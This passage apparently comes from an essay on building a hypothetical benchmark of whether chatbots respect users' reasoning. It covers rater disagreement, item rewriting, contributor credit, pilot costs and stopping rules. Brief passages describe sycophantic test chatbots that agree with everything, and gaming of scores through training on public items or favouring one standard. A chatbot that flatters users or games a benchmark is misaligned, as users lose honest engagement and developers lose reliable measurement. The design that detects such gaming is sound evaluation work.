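Suppose two raters say that a reply respects the user's reasoning and one says it doesn't, so the real shares are 0.67 and 0.33. A judge that predicts 0.60 and 0.40 is off by 0.13, while one that is certain the reply passes is off by 0.67. If judges were scored only on matching the majority, both would get full marks. For ratings on a scale, the organisers use a related measure that penalises predicting a nearby rating less than predicting a distant one.

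In the other method, the program predicts each rater's own answer and is scored on how many it gets wrong. In 2025 the three systems that best predicted the shares all predicted individual answers first and then added them up. The winning team found that examples of a rater's earlier answers helped a lot and demographic details hardly helped, although another team got some benefit from nationality and ethnicity. All the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a program could predict the answers of a scholar it had never seen.

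These methods grade the judge, but a chatbot's score needs different treatment because one reply can't satisfy two incompatible standards. The invented benchmark therefore reports settled and disputed items separately. The chatbot passed 82% of the settled items, and it passed 45% of the disputed items under one standard and 70% under the other. If the benchmark reported only a single average, a developer could raise the score by favoring one standard without anyone noticing.

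The raters answer yes or no and give a one-sentence reason. A five-point scale may not be more informative, because experts use scales differently. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that some evaluators were consistently stricter than others, so the same number could reflect different thresholds. Some raters will still be stricter on a yes-or-no question, but the organiser can easily spot this by comparing each rater's pass rate with their co-raters' pass rate on the same replies.

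### What to do when raters split two to one

A two-to-one split is weak evidence of a real dispute. If a share p of all scholars would pass a reply, the chance that three of them chosen at random will split is

3p(1 − p)

When 80% of scholars would pass a reply, three raters will still split 48% of the time, making the item look contested. Contested items can also look settled, since three raters will all agree 37% of the time even if scholars divide 70 to 30. The organiser should therefore recheck all the split items and a sample of the unanimous ones.

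*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four reasons why raters differ. The item may be unclear, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". A rater may have a consistent tendency, such as strictness. A rater may be tired or distracted. Or the raters may understand the item but hold different views about it.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried a practical way to separate labelling mistakes from real disagreement. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

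In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said they could cost as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason, even though two colleagues accepted it. Overall, people stood by about 89% of their reasons. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the reasons that people had rejected as their own mistakes, and to 0.69 when they instead removed those that most of the other raters had rejected. Removing unpopular answers automatically raises agreement, which explains some of the rise. The more useful finding is that people still disagreed after the researchers removed the mistakes.

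The same method works for the great-grandfather's letters. Two raters fail the chatbot's reply because it replaced the woman's conclusion with its own. The third passes it because she had asked what the chatbot thought. A month later, all three reread the reasons.

| What the second look shows | Likely explanation | What the organiser does |
|---|---|---|
| The third rater no longer accepts their own reason | A slip | Corrects the rating and keeps the item |
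| The raters had assumed different things about what she wanted | A vague item | Has the author rewrite it, and finds three new raters |
| They agree on what happened, and both sides stand by their reasons | A real dispute | Keeps both verdicts and adds six more raters |
| The third rater is also out of step on most other items | A lenient rater | Asks how that person understood the question |

The raters disagreed because two thought the woman wanted help checking her argument and the third thought she wanted a verdict. The item's author rewrites the woman's message so that she asks the chatbot to say frankly whether she is wrong. If three new raters all pass the reply, the original item was vague. If they disagree again because one believes even a frank reply should first ask why she discounted the family story, the dispute is about what respect requires, and rewriting the item further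 would only hide it. The original version is worth keeping too, in case a rewrite has replaced a hard question with an easy one.

Publishing the reasons lets other people check these decisions. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data analysis, releases each reviewer's vote and rationale. In one case, the benchmark's rule barred an analysis because a measurement check came out at 4.82, below the threshold of 5. Two reviewers thought the margin was too narrow to rule out a rough analysis, and the third couldn't decide. Someone who saw only the votes might think the item was badly written, when the reviewers were questioning the cut-off.

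Disagreement can also follow a pattern across the whole benchmark. Chew and colleagues propose checking who accepts whose reasons. If people mostly have trouble with the same items, they are probably all trying to measure one thing. If historians keep accepting other historians' reasons and rejecting the psychologists', a single score mixes two standards. When they tried their approach on the sentence pairs, the result depended on what they counted as an error. Errors varied more between items than between people when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely between people when measured against each person's own later judgement. The test had only four raters, so it is more a demonstration of the approach than a finding.

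In the invented benchmark, raters split on 80 of the 240 items. The organiser sends those and 20 unanimous ones back for a second look, which takes each rater 12 minutes per item. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, the second round took a little over half as long as the first. Of the 80 splits, 10 come from slips, 40 from vague items and 30 from real disputes. The second look, the rewriting and the extra ratings each take 60 hours, and together they add $18,000 to the cost.

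### Arranging credit that the home discipline recognises

A scholar's department may not reward work on a benchmark. For *Opportunities for review, promotion, and tenure reform*, McKiernan, Alperin and colleagues (2019) collected more than 800 documents on promotion and tenure from 129 American and Canadian universities. Over 90% of the institutions emphasised traditional publications such as articles and books. Depending on the type of institution, only 6% to 16% mentioned data, often as something that would count for less. None of the social science units in the sample recognised data.

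A further problem in history is that a specialised research monograph earns the most academic credit, while translations, critical editions and reference works often earn none, according to Perspectives on History (2023), the magazine of the American Historical Association. A set of benchmark items with commentaries looks much more like a critical edition than a monograph. In Times Higher Education's *Reward historians for doing public-facing work, AHA says*, the historian Gregory Smoak describes young colleagues who avoided work for the public because they feared they wouldn't finish their book. Historians invited to write benchmark items would probably have the same fear.

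The history profession's guidelines recognize more kinds of work than its departments usually do. The American Historical Association (2023) says that collecting and describing source material is scholarship, that reviewers can assess work after its publication, and that people should explain their part in joint projects. It also acknowledges that historians have adopted its earlier recommendations unevenly. The abstract for the American Historical Association's *AHA Session 77* (2026) credits the guidelines with starting valuable conversations in departments, which falls short of changing who gets promoted.

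A paper with 40 authors could be a problem for contributors seeking promotion. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, studied 532 policies for promotion to full professor, from 121 countries. They estimate that 46% take account of the order of authors, 26% the role each author played and 19% the number of authors. These figures combine all disciplines and don't show whether a long author list counts against a candidate. Psychologists may mind long lists less than historians, since large replication projects in psychology have had hundreds of authors.

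The safest plan is to give each contributor a publication of their own as well as a share in the joint paper. In the invented benchmark, a philosophy journal, a history journal and a psychology journal each agree to a special issue before the organiser invites anyone. A contributor can expand one commentary into a signed, peer-reviewed article about, say, how amateur historians reason from family letters. The article has to make sense to readers who don't care about chatbots, because those readers will include some members of promotion committees.

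The dataset gets a permanent identifier so that others can cite it, and the joint paper lists what each contributor did. Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues (2024), in *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions*, advise departments to ask outside referees specifically about a candidate's data, and to let candidates describe how others have used it. The University of California's *making data count in academic evaluation* (2025) offers templates, including sample policy wording, a CV format and questions for referees. An organiser could send these templates to each contributor's head of department with a short letter.

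Organisers need to settle authorship before the work starts. Parra Escartín and colleagues found respondents evenly divided on whether the lead annotators should be authors of a shared task's main paper, and one respondent had never received any credit for annotating. The hypothetical organiser promises authorship to everyone who completes their items and ratings.

If most of the people who accept are retired or already have tenure, the credit isn't working. They may do excellent work, but they have less time left to build a career on the problem.

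### Running a pilot

In the pilot, four scholars from each discipline write one item each, and all 12 rate all 12 items. That takes 72 hours and costs $7,200, a tenth of the main round. Because everyone rates every item, the organiser can see whether scholars disagree more across disciplines than within them, which is hard to detect when only three people rate each item.

| Stage | Hours | Cost |
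|---|---|---|
| Writing the definitions | 144 | $14,400 |
| Pilot | 72 | $7,200 |
| Main round | 720 | $72,000 |
| Second look, rewriting and extra ratings | 180 | $18,000 |
| Total | 1,116 | $111,600 |

The total leaves out the organiser's salary, the computing and the special issues. It also relies on a guess that each item takes two hours to write. If it takes four, the main round alone would cost $120,000, so the most valuable use of the pilot is probably to time its writers.

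The pilot should include two deliberately bad chatbots. One answers everything with "What do you think?" and the other agrees with whatever the user says. Neither engages with the user's reasoning, but both could score well under a careless definition. If either outscores an ordinary chatbot, the scholars need to revise the definition.

It is simpler to word every question so that "yes" is good. Some of MA-Bench's items described a mistake, so a "pass" meant the mistake was present. Experts and the AI judge both agreed less on these, and the builders had to correct 13 items worded the other way round.

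The organiser writes down in advance that the project will stop if more than half of the pilot items are still vague after one rewrite, or if fewer than eight of the 12 scholars want to continue.

### Planning the second round and the end

The organiser also has to decide what success means before the main round, when nobody yet knows which result would be flattering.

| Question | When to check | Continue if | Stop or redesign if |
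|---|---|---|---|
| Are newcomers still working on the problem? | Two years after the last payment | At least 10 of the 30 have published on it again | Fewer than 5 have |
| Did the benchmark cause it? | At the same time | At least 6 more have done so than among the 30 who lost the draw | The two groups look alike |
| Does each discipline come back? | At the second round | At least a third of each returns | Any discipline falls below a fifth |
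| Does anyone use the scores? | After one year | A developer has changed something because of them | Nobody outside the project has run the test |

Ten out of 30 is a third, about the share of prolific speech researchers who stayed in language research after DARPA's tests. The special issues don't count towards the ten, because the organiser arranged them. Two years is short for the humanities, where a journal can take that long to publish an article, so submitted manuscripts, conference papers and new courses should count too, under a separate heading.

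If 10 of the 30 people who won the draw took up the subject, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, because the sample is so small. If four of the 30 who lost the draw also took it up, the benchmark would seem to have recruited six extra scholars at about $18,600 each, but that difference could still be due to chance. Repeating the draw in the second round would give a firmer answer. If the estimate held up, the benchmark would seem cheap compared with a fellowship, although a fellow would spend a year on the problem and might contribute far more.

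In the second round, the people who wrote the best critiques join the group that revises the definition. This gives them a reason to return, and the group gains members who have seen how the test goes wrong. New contributors write 80 items to replace a third of the old ones, and the rest stay so that scores can be compared between rounds. The signs of narrowing seen in other benchmarks apply here too, especially new items that copy the style of the last round's favourites.

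Of the benchmark's 240 items, 160 are public and 80 are hidden. If a chatbot passes 90% of the public items but only 70% of the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained on the public ones, and they need replacing. The conditions for closing the benchmark are also announced in advance, which seems to be rare. It closes once leading chatbots' replies to the hidden items do as well as replies written by the scholars, or once a critique persuades most of the contributors that the definition is wrong. Otherwise it ends after three rounds, unless a group that includes people from outside the original team asks to take it over.

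LeWiDi's organisers release the test answers after each contest and leave the website open to new entries. When a benchmark on respect for reasoning is retired, its organisers could likewise release the hidden items, the ratings and all the raters' reasons. A psychologist could use the 30 disputed items to study how experts disagree, even long after every chatbot could pass the rest.
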